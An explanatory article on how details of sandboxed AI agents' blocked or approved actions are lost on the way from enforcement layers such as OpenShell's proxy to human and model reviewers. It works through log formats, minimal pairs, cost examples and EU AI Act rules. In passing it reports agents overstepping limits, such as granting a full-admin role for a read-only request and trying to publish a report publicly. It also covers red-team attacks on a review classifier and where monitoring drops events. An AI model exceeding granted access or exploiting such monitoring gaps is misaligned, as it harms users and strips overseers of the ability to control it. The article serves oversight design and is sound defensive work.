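# Information lost between AI enforcement layers and the humans overseeing them

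## How an agent's action reaches a human reviewer

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send requests to other computers, usually to finish a task that a person described in a sentence or two. It needs real access to be of much use. The introduction to OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, lists reading files, installing packages, calling online services and using credentials among the things that make agents useful. The same access lets an agent upload source code to the wrong place, read the keys to a company's servers, or try to gain more privileges than its operators gave it.

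Operators often run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The software that enforces these limits is called the enforcement layer. It may be a rule in the operating system's kernel, a proxy that all network traffic must pass through, or a permission gate that holds an action until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer is usually a person and sometimes a second AI model.

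A reviewer rarely sees an agent's action directly. Instead, they see a prompt, a log line or a summary, several steps removed from the software that stopped the agent, and each step can drop details. Many details don't matter, but some are decision-relevant, meaning that the right decision would change if they were different. A reviewer might therefore approve a harmful action either because they missed the danger on the screen or because the screen never showed it. These two failures look alike from the outside but need very different fixes.

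### One file, one blocked request

The OpenShell developer zredlined (2026) published a complete run of a small task in *feat*, a pull request (a proposed code change) that the project merged in May. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, had instructions to write one Markdown file to a scratch GitHub repository. The sandbox's policy allowed it to read from GitHub's programming interface at api.github.com but not to write there. The agent used the command-line tool curl to send a PUT request, which GitHub uses to create or update files, and the proxy refused it. The agent then drafted a rule that would permit the write, submitted it for approval and waited. After the rule was approved, the agent tried again and created the file. The process took about two minutes. In this demonstration, a script gave the approval in place of the developer who would ordinarily decide.

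### Connection-level and request-level rules

Whether that approval was a small concession or a very large one depends on the kind of rule.

A connection-level rule, at layer 4 (L4) of the standard networking model, covers only the traffic's destination, which consists of the host (api.github.com) and the port (443, the usual one for encrypted web traffic). A request-level rule, at layer 7 (L7), also covers the web method of each request, such as GET for reading or PUT for writing, and the path, which on GitHub identifies the repository and the file. OpenShell also checks the calling program. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a connection goes through only if the destination and the program both match an entry in the same block of the policy.

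A beginner's exercise in NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* shows the difference. Under a read-only rule, curl fetches a line of text from api.github.com. The exercise then uses curl to try to open an issue (a bug report or request) in someone's repository. The connection succeeds because the host is on the list of allowed hosts, but the proxy refuses the POST request inside it.

For the blocked file, a reviewer could approve either kind of rule, and both would unblock the task. A request-level rule would let curl send only PUT requests to one path in one repository, while a connection-level rule would let it send anything to api.github.com, including a request to delete the repository if the agent's access token permits that. The two rules would look identical on a screen that shows only host and port, as they did in OpenShell's command-line display until zredlined's change.

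The policy itself can be less strict than it looks. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, request rules apply to a destination only if its entry names a protocol that the proxy can inspect. Without one, the proxy by default still decrypts the traffic and parses any web requests, but allows every method and path. Where request rules do exist, the default mode is "audit", in which the proxy logs violations but still forwards the requests. It blocks them only in "enforce" mode. A sandbox in audit mode would have let the agent write the Markdown file and logged the violation.

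A policy can also use both kinds for the same host. The sample policy in NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* has request-level rules for curl's access to api.github.com but a connection-level entry for Python and its package installers at the same address, so the program that sends a write determines which kind applies.

### From the refusal to the decision

Information about the blocked request passes through six stages: the enforcement point, the event, transport and storage, the summary, the screen, and the decision.

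The enforcement point here is the proxy. OpenShell gives every sandbox a supervisor, a trusted program that launches the agent as a restricted process and checks its network traffic. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* places the supervisor where a program's identity, file access and outgoing requests are all visible. No later stage has more information than this. When the proxy refused the PUT request, it also sent the agent an error with the method, the path, a description of the missing rule and a list of next steps.

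The supervisor then writes an event, which records the action and the enforcement layer's decision about it. NVIDIA's tutorial shows an event from a nearly identical case, in which Anthropic's agent Claude Code tries to save a file called `hello_world.py`. The event has fields for the method, full path, decision to deny, host, port, protocol, policy name and reason for the refusal, but none for the text that the agent meant to put in the file.

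Transport and storage come next, and here one event can exist in several versions. NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* lists three:

- a one-line shorthand, which is always on;
- a full structured record in a local file, in a standard format for security logs called the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which an operator has to switch on;
- an export of the full record to an outside collector, off by default.

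The supervisor pushes its log lines to the gateway, the central service that holds OpenShell's state and settings, and NVIDIA's command-line tool reads them from there. With default settings, the reviewer therefore receives the one-line version. The supervisor itself keeps at most three daily log files in each format, according to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*.

The shorthand log line is already a summary. For the refused write, it begins `HTTP:PUT [MED] DENIED`, where MED stands for medium severity, and continues with the address, the policy and the reason. The reviewer approves a proposed rule rather than the log line, and that rule is a further summary. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes two ways to produce a proposal. In the first, an automatic drafter collects refusals and groups them by host, port and program. If it has samples of the requests, it can propose a rule with a method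 and path; otherwise it proposes a connection-level rule. In the second, the agent writes the proposal using the details in the error reply, as Codex did.

An agent's proposal comes with a rationale. Codex's was that curl should be able to write one file, for this run, in this repository only. This is narration, the agent's own description of what it is doing, as opposed to what the enforcement layer observed. NVIDIA treats the rationale as supporting context and the structured rule as what the reviewer approves. The reviewer is still in a slightly odd position, because the agent under review wrote both the rationale and the rule.

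NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* documents a terminal display that shows the reviewer a blocked request's host, port and program, and its method and path "if available". The method and path may well be unavailable. If the proxy refuses an encrypted connection outright, the program never sends its request, so there is no method or path to display.

The reviewer can use that screen to approve the rule, reject it, or approve everything pending after one confirmation. On the command line, the reviewer can also give a reason for a rejection, such as NVIDIA's example, "Scope this to docs/ paths only", which the agent can use to draft a narrower rule. In zredlined's run, the sandbox had loaded the new rule 26 seconds after the first refusal, and the second PUT succeeded at 50 seconds.

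An approved rule stays in force until someone destroys the sandbox, so the reviewer is deciding about later matching requests as well as the one that prompted the question. Even the narrow rule for the Markdown file covers every later PUT that curl sends to the same path, whatever text it carries.

### Before or after, person or model

All of these methods require someone to approve an action before it reaches GitHub. OpenShell refuses the agent's first attempt and then asks for approval, so the approval applies to the second attempt. Review after the action cannot stop the write, but the reviewer can read the whole session instead of judging a single request while the agent waits. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used this kind of review. A model reads sessions after they end, including the agent's internal reasoning, and sends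 suspicious cases to people.

Models also review actions in advance. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a setting in Codex that sends approval requests to a second agent instead of stopping for a person. The sandbox and its limits stay the same, and the second agent reviews only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. It gets the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does. It does not get the first agent's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor does read when reviewing the same kind of agent.

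A reviewer can be a rule-checking program instead of a model or a person. *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (zredlined, 2026), a draft from later in May, describes a checker that examines each proposed rule for four specific dangers, such as giving a program access to a host it could not previously reach with credentials. Manual approval is the default, but if an operator has turned on automatic approval and the checker finds nothing new, the rule takes effect without a person reviewing it. On a second run of the GitHub task, permission to read a public file was approved automatically, but permission to write was held for review with the checker's findings attached, because it would have given curl credentialed access to api.github.com.

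*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex in April 2026. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox with no approval step. The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox and went to the model reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

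A person faced three prompts here, compared with the 720 that manual approval would have required. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the ratios depend on the task and on how tightly an operator restricts the sandbox, and a high approval rate does not measure the dangers a reviewer missed. But with so few prompts reaching a person, anyone who wanted to know what the agent did would have to rely on the software's records for nearly all of it. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that an agent hiding its intentions could act entirely inside the sandbox, where the automated reviewer does not check, or could send that reviewer a request that seems harmless.

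### How detail goes missing

Detail can drop out between the enforcement point and the decision in six ways, the last of them deliberate.

- Sometimes nobody ever records it: the writers that save OpenShell's log files, as NVIDIA acknowledges, can drop events under heavy load.
- It can vanish between one format or channel and the next, as happens to OpenShell's events about filesystem restrictions, which may appear in the container's own logs but never enter the stream that goes to the gateway.
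- Software cuts it for length, and in zredlined's second run the stated reason for refusing the PUT breaks off partway through the file's path, although the full path survives earlier in the same line.
- A summary leaves it out, which is a risk whenever NVIDIA's automatic drafter folds a series of separate refusals into one entry for a host, port and program.
- A generic message takes its place, so that when OpenShell fails to obtain a temporary access token the error reply gives no cause.
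- Or someone withholds it for privacy or security, as NVIDIA does by keeping the content of WebSocket messages (a form of two-way web traffic) out of the logs altogether.

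## Deciding which details a reviewer needs

A blocked request contains dozens of facts, including the exact time and the version of curl that sent it, but most of them do not affect the reviewer's decision. Whoever designs the log and the screen therefore has to work out in advance which ones do. Intuition is a poor guide because the fact that separates a harmless action from a harmful one often does not appear in the command.

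### Finding the fields with minimal pairs

The designer first lists the kinds of action that the agent's tools and credentials allow. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sorts actions by risk, letting read-only operations run without approval and reserving stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. It makes sense to consider the riskiest kinds first.

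For each kind, the designer writes minimal pairs, which are pairs of events that differ in one detail and should get different decisions. The reviewer needs to see that detail. If the screen omits it, the two events look identical, and a reviewer who gives the same answer to the same display will get one of them wrong, however careful they are.

The designer then looks for another pair of events that agree on every field chosen so far, and stops when nobody can think of one. A list of an action's parts helps generate candidates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool call into seven parts: the chain of people and agents whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of what the user delegated, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. The designer can change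 one part at a time and ask whether the right decision changes too.

The table applies the procedure to four kinds of action.

| Action | What both events share | Allow | Refuse | Separating field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network request | curl, api.github.com, the path of one repository | GET, which reads its description | DELETE, which removes it | Method |
| Network request | curl, api.github.com, PUT | Writes a page of notes | Writes a workflow file that GitHub will run automatically | Path |
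| File deletion | The command `rm -rf data` | Runs in a scratch folder | Runs in the folder that holds the only copy of a customer database | Full path |
| Git push | The command `git push origin main`, the same commits | "origin" is the team's private repository | "origin" is a public repository | Destination and its visibility |
| Payment | €400 to the same named supplier | Uses the account number on file | Uses a different account number | Account number, next to the one on file |

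The designer needs at least one more pair of examples for the network request. Two PUT requests can go to the same path, one carrying meeting notes and the other a server's access key. OpenShell's event omits the text they carry, so a reviewer couldn't tell them apart on any screen built from it. The designer could add a flag from a scanner that looks for credentials, which would distinguish the two requests without copying the key into the log.

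The file deletion command is the same in both cases, and a prompt that shows only the command leaves out the working directory, which determines what "data" refers to. Even the full path may not be enough, because deleting a file is much more serious if it holds a day of unsaved work than if a copy exists in version control. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the model reviewer in Claude Code now gets the repository's git status, which lists uncommitted changes, before it judges a command such as `git reset --hard` that could discard them. The number of things affected can also matter. In one incident inside Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs), and the deletions it had queued would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

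Anthropic makes the same point about git pushes, which can be routine or a leak depending on where the code lands. The push command does not include the repository's visibility, so software has to look it up before the push runs. The event should also store the answer, because the owner could change the setting the next day and an investigator who checked later would not see what it was at the time of the push.

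Two transfers can also have the same payee, account, amount and invoice number, even though the second is a mistake because the company has already paid the invoice. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs the invoice's payment history, which no single payment request contains.

Sometimes a reviewer needs to see the user's instruction beside the agent's action to judge whether the action was appropriate. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Granting that role could be correct if the user had asked for a new administrator. A network proxy would record the same request in both cases.

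Once the list is complete, the designer follows each field from the enforcement point to the screen and repairs any stage that drops it. The same pairs can later serve as test cases. The approval itself must also include the field, because it may cover future actions. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. If a reviewer sees a safe path but approves a connection-level rule, both actions in the pair will go through from then on.

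This procedure finds only the differences that someone thinks of. Past incidents and simulated attacks can supply pairs that a designer would miss. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Few people would have thought to list "what the agent does when the upload fails" as a kind of action.

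### Why later stages cannot restore a lost field

Suppose the event keeps only the host and port. A later stage can reformat it, translate it or have a model write a fluent paragraph about it, but the reviewer still won't know whether the request was a GET or a DELETE. A basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, puts this in general terms. Let X be what the agent did, Y the event and Z the screen. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

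I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The screen cannot carry more information about the action than the event does. The two sides are equal when someone who has read the screen would learn nothing more about the action from the event.

A model summarising an event with few details may fill in a likely method or purpose. This addition is a guess based on what such requests usually look like, and it contains no information about this particular request beyond what the event held. A reviewer may also find the guess harder to spot than a blank.

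Because of the condition "only through Y", the inequality does not rule out going back to make a new observation. Anthropic's reviewer does this when it checks a repository's visibility, and so does OpenAI's when it runs a read-only check. These lookups require an identifier. A screen that has only api.github.com, without the repository's name, cannot fetch the repository's visibility. Some facts also disappear once the action runs, since nobody can inspect a file after the agent has deleted the only copy. If the record cannot hold every separating field, it should at least hold the identifiers that let someone look up the rest while they still exist.

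### What a missing field costs

The inequality measures information in bits, but a reviewer cares about mistakes. To illustrate the difference, an agent might send 200 requests to one host, of which 170 are safe reads, 20 are safe writes and 10 are harmful writes. Blocking a safe request carries a penalty of 1 unit, for the delay, and allowing a harmful one carries a penalty of 50.

The reviewer can only treat requests differently if they look different. For each group of requests that look alike, the cheaper choice is to allow them all or block them all, so the lowest possible total cost is

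C = Σ min(50 × h, 1 × s)

where h and s are the numbers of harmful and safe requests in each group, and the sum runs over the groups.

| What the reviewer knows | Best policy | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Block everything | min(500, 190) | 190 |
| Host and method | Allow reads, block writes | min(0, 170) + min(500, 20) | 20 |
| Host, method and path | Block only the harmful writes | Every group is all safe or all harmful | 0 |

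The last row assumes the path separates the safe writes from the harmful ones. If the harm were in the text of the request, knowing the path might not help, and the cost could stay at 20.

With these costs, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 51. A reviewer who knows only the host faces a 1 in 20 chance of harm on every request and should refuse them all, even though 95% are safe. Approving them all instead would bring the total cost to 500. Both policies are bad, but not because the reviewer is careless. More training or time to think would not help, because the screen doesn't show enough to tell harmful requests from safe ones.

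Telling the reviewer the method removes about half of their uncertainty about whether a given request is harmful (about 0.15 of 0.29 bits), but it removes nearly nine-tenths of the loss, which falls from 190 to 20. A designer who ranked fields by the information they carry could therefore rank them wrongly. The value of knowing the method also depends on how large a loss each error causes. If allowing a harmful request caused a loss of less than 2 units, the best policy would be to allow everything whether or not the reviewer knew the method, so knowing it would have no value.

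Fields that are sometimes missing need particular care. Suppose the path is missing from a fifth of the writes at random, so that 4 safe writes and 2 harmful ones reach the reviewer without it. Refusing all six causes a loss of 4 units, while approving them because the reviewer takes the blank to mean they are safe causes a loss of 100. The screen should therefore mark a missing path as unknown.

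### Why the result holds for any costs

An operator with different work would choose different numbers from those above, but the statistician David Blackwell proved that extra detail cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker, whatever the numbers. His theorem compares "experiments", meaning any sources of observations whose probabilities depend on the true state of affairs. Events and screens are both experiments in this sense.

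One experiment is a garbling of another if a person could produce it from the other without knowing the truth. For an event x, a screen y and a true state s, such as "harmful" or "safe", that means

Q(y | s) = Σ P(x | s) × K(y | x)

with the sum taken over all possible events. P is the chance that an action of type s produces event x, and Q is the chance that it produces screen y. K is the chance that event x appears as screen y, and it must not depend on s. When software cuts a field, K is always 0 or 1, because each event leads to exactly one display. When software drops records at random under heavy load, K lies somewhere in between.

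Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that in every decision problem, a decision-maker with the original experiment can achieve any expected loss they could achieve with a garbled version. This is because a reviewer who has the full event could always cover up the extra fields and decide as they would have with the shorter screen, so having the event cannot leave them worse off.

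*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) applies this to monitoring. An operator can always reduce a detailed log to a sparse one, but the sparse log may not support every policy that the detailed one would. It is therefore usually safer to record too much and trim it for display than to trim before recording, as long as the operator can store the sensitive parts safely.

Blackwell's 1951 paper also proved the converse for cases with only two possible states, such as harmful and safe. In those cases, if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

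Suppose one screen shows the method without the path, and another shows the path without the method. Neither is a garbling of the other, so by the converse each is better for some decision, and neither is better for all decisions. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes the value of a signal for one fixed decision from a ranking that holds for all decisions. Designing an approval screen is the easier problem because the decision is fixed. The designer can drop any field that never separates a pair, and the reviewer will decide just as well. An investigator who reads the same record a month later may have a different question and need the dropped field, which is another reason to keep it in storage.

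### Giving a model reviewer more context

Theory gives the direction of the effect but not its size in a working system. Some evidence on size comes from Anthropic's August 2026 account of auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a model reviewer, called the classifier, allows or blocks each of the agent's tool calls instead of the user being asked. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones with Anthropic.

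Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by adding the repository's visibility, the git state and a set of data-handling rules to its context. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the classifier had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

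This is fairly good evidence that context at the point of decision matters. The results on unseen attacks are the strongest part, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from context. Anthropic describes added context as the main change but not the only one, and it reports no separate result for a version that differed only in context. The data-handling rules also differ from the other two additions because they are instructions. A rule against putting confidential code in public places works only if the classifier can find out whether the destination is public, and Anthropic says it added the destination check to make the rules enforceable.

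Anthropic warns against reading the 7% figure as the miss rate in everyday use, since the attacks were deliberately hard. Its account also omits whether the hardened classifier blocks more safe actions. This matters because a reviewer that refused all 200 requests in the worked example would miss no harm but would also block 190 safe ones.

### When more detail makes review worse

People cannot absorb everything a sandbox records. Blackwell's theorem does not address this limit, because it assumes an ideal reader with unlimited attention. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the result for any "Bayesian decision maker", someone who updates the odds correctly on whatever they observe. Such a reader can ignore a useless field without effort, but a real reviewer needs time even to decide to ignore it, and it may be rational to act on incomplete information when the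 rest is tedious to read.

Reviewers also become less attentive as prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This result concerns the number of prompts, not the number of fields in each, but reading a crowded prompt probably uses the same limited attention.

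The worked example shows that extra detail helps only if the reviewer reads it, and that it can otherwise make the outcome worse. A perfect reader who knows the path has a penalty of 0. Suppose the path sits among thirty other fields, and a tired reviewer overlooks it on one of the ten harmful writes. The penalty is now 50, compared with 20 if the reviewer had no path and refused every write.

The aim is for the default view to show only the fields that separate the pairs. AWS takes a similar position. It warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, without the reasoning, data sources or likely consequences, but it also wants to spare them from "wading through raw logs". It recommends storing the full context before sending the approval request, making it available in the interface where the reviewer decides, and highlighting the key factors.

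Software can also use a separating field to filter requests before a person reviews them. In the example, a rule that allows reads would handle 170 of the 200 requests using the method alone. The reviewer would then have 30 writes left and would need to compare only their paths.

How much detail is enough also depends on the reader. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that developers need detailed records of what the agent did, auditors need to know which version of the policy applied, and users need a clear account of what happened and what they can still change. A short summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred, and a full record can expose private data. The paper proposes a separate view for each role, all connected to one identifier for the action and one source record. A short view is then much less risky, because a reviewer who doubts it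 can open the source record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, the choice of details will also become a legal matter. The European Union's AI Act has separate articles on logs and human oversight, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Being an agent does not by itself put a system in this class. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk systems.

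The record-keeping rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

Human oversight comes under the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

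- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act, which previously faced a deadline of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August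 2030 with or without such a change.

The Act does not name the fields that a log of an agent's actions should contain. Article 12 gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant. A log with only the host and port of each request might satisfy the basic requirement for automatic recording. But a read and a deletion produce the same line there, so the provider would find it much harder to argue that the log lets a person detect anomalies, as Article 14 requires.

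## Recording the event and carrying it from one format to the next

A separating field can reach a reviewer only if some software observed it when the agent acted. A network proxy, a kernel rule and a permission gate each observe a different part of the same action, so the operator's choice of where to enforce a limit determines what the record can contain. The record then passes through several formats on its way to the reviewer, and any conversion can lose a field.

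### What each enforcement point can observe

Before OpenShell's proxy opens a connection, a policy engine decides whether to allow it. OpenShell's *Sandbox Architecture*, as it stood in May 2026, lists the engine's inputs: the destination's host and port, the program requesting the connection, the chain of programs that launched it, and any script paths on their command lines. The script paths help because many agents run inside an interpreter. If Claude Code runs as a Node.js script, the operating system reports the program as `/usr/bin/node`, and the agent's name appears only on the command line. But a process can usually change its command line to any text, and NVIDIA now uses these paths only as diagnostic context, never to authorise access.

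The proxy can read the method and path only if it decrypts the traffic. In April 2026, NVIDIA said OpenShell decrypted traffic only for destinations where the operator had enabled it, but it now decrypts by default. An operator can still turn decryption off for one destination with `tls: skip`, for example when the service requires the client's own certificate. The proxy then relays traffic it cannot read, so its log for that destination would look the same whether the agent had read a file or deleted a repository.

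OpenShell leaves file access to Landlock, a Linux kernel feature. The operator's rules specify only which paths an agent may read and which it may also write, and the kernel refuses everything else. None of the ten event classes in NVIDIA's logging documentation covers an individual file access. Landlock appears only under configuration changes, where OpenShell logs the number of rules at start-up and warns of any path the sandbox had to skip. If the kernel refused an agent's attempt to open a private key, the operator would have no OpenShell event to look for. Docker, whose Docker Sandboxes product also isolates agents, does have a record type for decisions about file paths.

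None of these enforcement points has the user's instruction. The policy engine's inputs don't include it, and the kernel cannot access it. A permission gate inside the agent's own program can access the conversation, which is in the same program. This is how the model reviewers in Codex and Claude Code can compare an action with the request behind it. An operator who relies on a sandbox has to fetch the instruction from the agent's session and join it to the event afterwards.

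### What OpenShell writes down

When curl reads a line of text from api.github.com, OpenShell's shorthand log gets two lines. Without their closing brackets, which name the policy, they are:

- `NET:OPEN [INFO] ALLOWED /usr/bin/curl(58) -> api.github.com:443`
- `HTTP:GET [INFO] ALLOWED GET https://api.github.com/zen`

The program appears only in the network line, and the method and full address only in the web line. In NVIDIA's sample the two lines are 72 milliseconds apart, and a reader can pair them by time and host. That stops working when the sandbox is busy. If curl and a Python script both connect to api.github.com in the same second and one of them sends a DELETE, the shorthand may not be enough to work out which program sent it.

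The full structured record can hold much more detail than the shorthand. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* includes a sample record of a refused `curl https://github.com`, with the complete command line, the process number, the destination's IP address, the sandbox's name and a unique identifier for the event. However, the sandbox never sends this version to the gateway. Even after an operator turns on full records, the gateway's log service and the `openshell logs` command still return shorthand, so anyone who wants the command line has to collect it from the supervisor.

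The supervisor's copy does not last long either. With the Docker and Podman drivers, the log files are stored in temporary storage, and on Kubernetes they are stored in a volume that belongs to the supervisor's pod. Operators will probably lose the logs unless they set up external log collection before tearing down the sandbox.

### Where events disappear

The supervisor sends its console output through a queue that holds 1,024 lines. When the queue is full, the supervisor drops new lines instead of delaying enforcement. Ordinary diagnostics share the queue with shorthand events and full records, so a burst of unimportant messages could cause the supervisor to drop a line reporting a refusal. Turning on full records adds a second line for each event, so the queue fills sooner.

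A similar queue feeds the gateway. In the May 2026 design, it had the same length and the same rule, and OpenShell silently dropped lines that did not fit. The gateway kept the latest 2,000 lines for each sandbox. If the supervisor's log sender could not connect to the gateway at all, it stopped trying, and the gateway received no log lines from that sandbox for as long as the sandbox existed. An empty log on the operator's screen could therefore mean that the agent had done nothing or that the connection had failed.

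If one of these queues had dropped the record of the refused GitHub write, the proxy would still have refused the write, but the reviewer would have missed the attempt. Losing the record of a write that the policy allows is more serious, because the write goes ahead and the record may have been the only trace of it outside GitHub.

OpenShell can also export traces, which are timed records of the steps in handling a request. For refusals the proxy makes without inspecting a web request, NVIDIA caps the dedicated trace entries at 10 per destination in a burst, plus one per second after that. Sixty such refusals for one destination within five seconds would leave about 15 entries. The log still gets an event for each refusal (subject to the queues), so log events are a better basis for counting attempts.

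Sequence numbers can reveal some of the losses. OpenShell numbers the records for each inspected web request, starting from 1, so a jump from 2 to 4 means a record is missing. But the count restarts with every request, so there is no gap if all the records for a request disappear, or only the last one. A running count for the whole sandbox would reveal a missing request as soon as a later record arrived.

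NVIDIA is fairly open about these limits, and has become more so. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* stated that the export wrote every event and suggested it for compliance archives. The current version calls collection "best-effort" and states that it does not guarantee a complete audit history. An organisation that chose the export because of the April wording may still treat its records as complete.

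OpenShell logs some of the gaps in its own inspection. It can pass WebSocket traffic through an inspection program, but the first version of this feature handles only text messages and lets binary ones through uninspected. For these, NVIDIA's format has a coverage event that gives the message type as binary and the size in bytes, without implying that anyone inspected the contents. An investigator can see, for example, that 512 bytes went out uninspected. But the event's severity is informational, the same as for a routine allowed connection, so a reviewer who filters for medium severity and above will not see it.

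Warnings about skipped filesystem paths have the opposite problem. A skipped path means the sandbox is running with a different filesystem policy from the one the operator wrote, and NVIDIA rates the event as medium severity so that nobody overlooks it. But like OpenShell's other filesystem events, it never reaches the gateway or even the supervisor's own file. NVIDIA's security guidance mentions a high-severity finding when the sandbox cannot fully apply the policy. An operator can trigger the condition once to see which alert arrives and where.

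Other gaps are deliberate. When an access token fails, OpenShell sends an uninformative reply, which on one route has no text at all. The reply still carries a request ID, which someone with access to the sandbox's records can use to look up what happened. The gateway handles failed logins similarly. The caller gets the same error whatever went wrong, while the event includes one of nine reasons, such as an expired credential or an unknown identity. A detailed error could help an attacker find a way in, so it seems right to give the caller a vague reply and the reviewer an exact record. But if someone builds the reviewer's screen from the caller's error, the reviewer won't see the exact reason there.

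### How two formats come to disagree

An event that was stored intact can still lose information when it moves to another system. Security teams usually want events from different products in one central system, so a program called a parser rewrites each event to fit that system's schema, the list of fields, types and values it permits. Where the two schemas differ, the parser may have to drop a value, guess one, or put one in a field that doesn't quite fit, often without reporting an error.

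**Absent fields.** When a field is missing, software often falls back on a default. OpenShell's log lines have a "source" field, which is either "gateway" for the trusted central service or "sandbox" for the supervisor. Older lines have no source, and the software treated them as coming from the gateway, so any sandbox line among them would have been misattributed. Data formats can encourage such defaults. In Protocol Buffers, a common format for messages between services, a plain number or true-or-false field that the sender left out normally reads as 0 or false.

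Docker's records can be misread in a similar way. The field `enforcement_mode` shows whether Docker was enforcing the organisation's policy, only recording what the policy would have decided, or applying no governance at all. Records of resolved network approvals and of declined approvals for agent tools omit this field. If a parser filled in the missing value as "off", investigators would wrongly conclude that the sandbox was ungoverned while a person was making a decision about it.

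The mode, when present, is important for interpreting the decision. One of Docker's sample records has the decision "deny" and the mode "audit". In audit mode, Docker records decisions without enforcing the policy, yet the caption describes the request as blocked. The matching rule was local, which may explain the difference. A reviewer who saw only "deny" would have no reason to ask whether the request had gone through.

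To conform to OCSF 1.8.0, NVIDIA moved the sandbox's identity from the `container` field to `device.container` in the supervisor's records and `unmapped.sandbox_id` in the gateway's. Some events about internal connections also changed class, from network activity to a general "event" class. NVIDIA tells operators to update their parsers and alert rules. An alert that still searches for `container.uid` will return no matches and no error, so operators could mistake the result for an absence of events.

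**Values collapsed to "other".** Fixed lists of permitted values need a catch-all. When a user or administrator changes something through the gateway, OpenShell codes the activity as create, update, delete or "Other" (99). Running a command inside a sandbox and forwarding a network port are both coded as 99. A second field records the exact operation, so nothing is lost yet, but a parser that copies only the activity code will lose the distinction between them.

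A downstream tool can lose far more detail than that. DefenseClaw is a Cisco product that oversees agents and can run them in OpenShell. According to Cisco's *Sandbox events*, its event for a failed run contains the error code "subprocess_exit", a message that the OpenShell subprocess exited with code 1, and the end of the error output. Its event for a policy change contains little more than the words "policy reload" and has no field for the rule that changed, so a reviewer could not tell from it whether someone had allowed one file write or opened access to a whole host. Cisco acknowledges that DefenseClaw has no dedicated record for each run.

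Many systems store data as a flat list of names and values, but a tool call may have parameters nested inside other parameters. Google Cloud's *Change log for OCSF* describes how, since November 2025, its parser has flattened one such field by joining the nested names with underscores, so that a `path` inside a `file` becomes `file_path`. If the original also had a separate field called `file_path`, the output has two entries with the same name and nothing to distinguish them.

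Flattening nested data can make names ambiguous, which is confusing in a log but can create a security hole in an enforcement layer. In *feat(l7): add JSON-RPC policy enforcement*, the OpenShell developer krishicks (2026) proposed rules that apply to the contents of JSON-RPC messages, the format agents use to call many external tools. The code flattened each message's parameters before checking them. The project's automated code reviewer found that a flattened name could be ambiguous, so the policy might check one value while the server acted on another. The requested fix was either to refuse ambiguous names or to keep the nesting. The proposal was still open in mid-June 2026.

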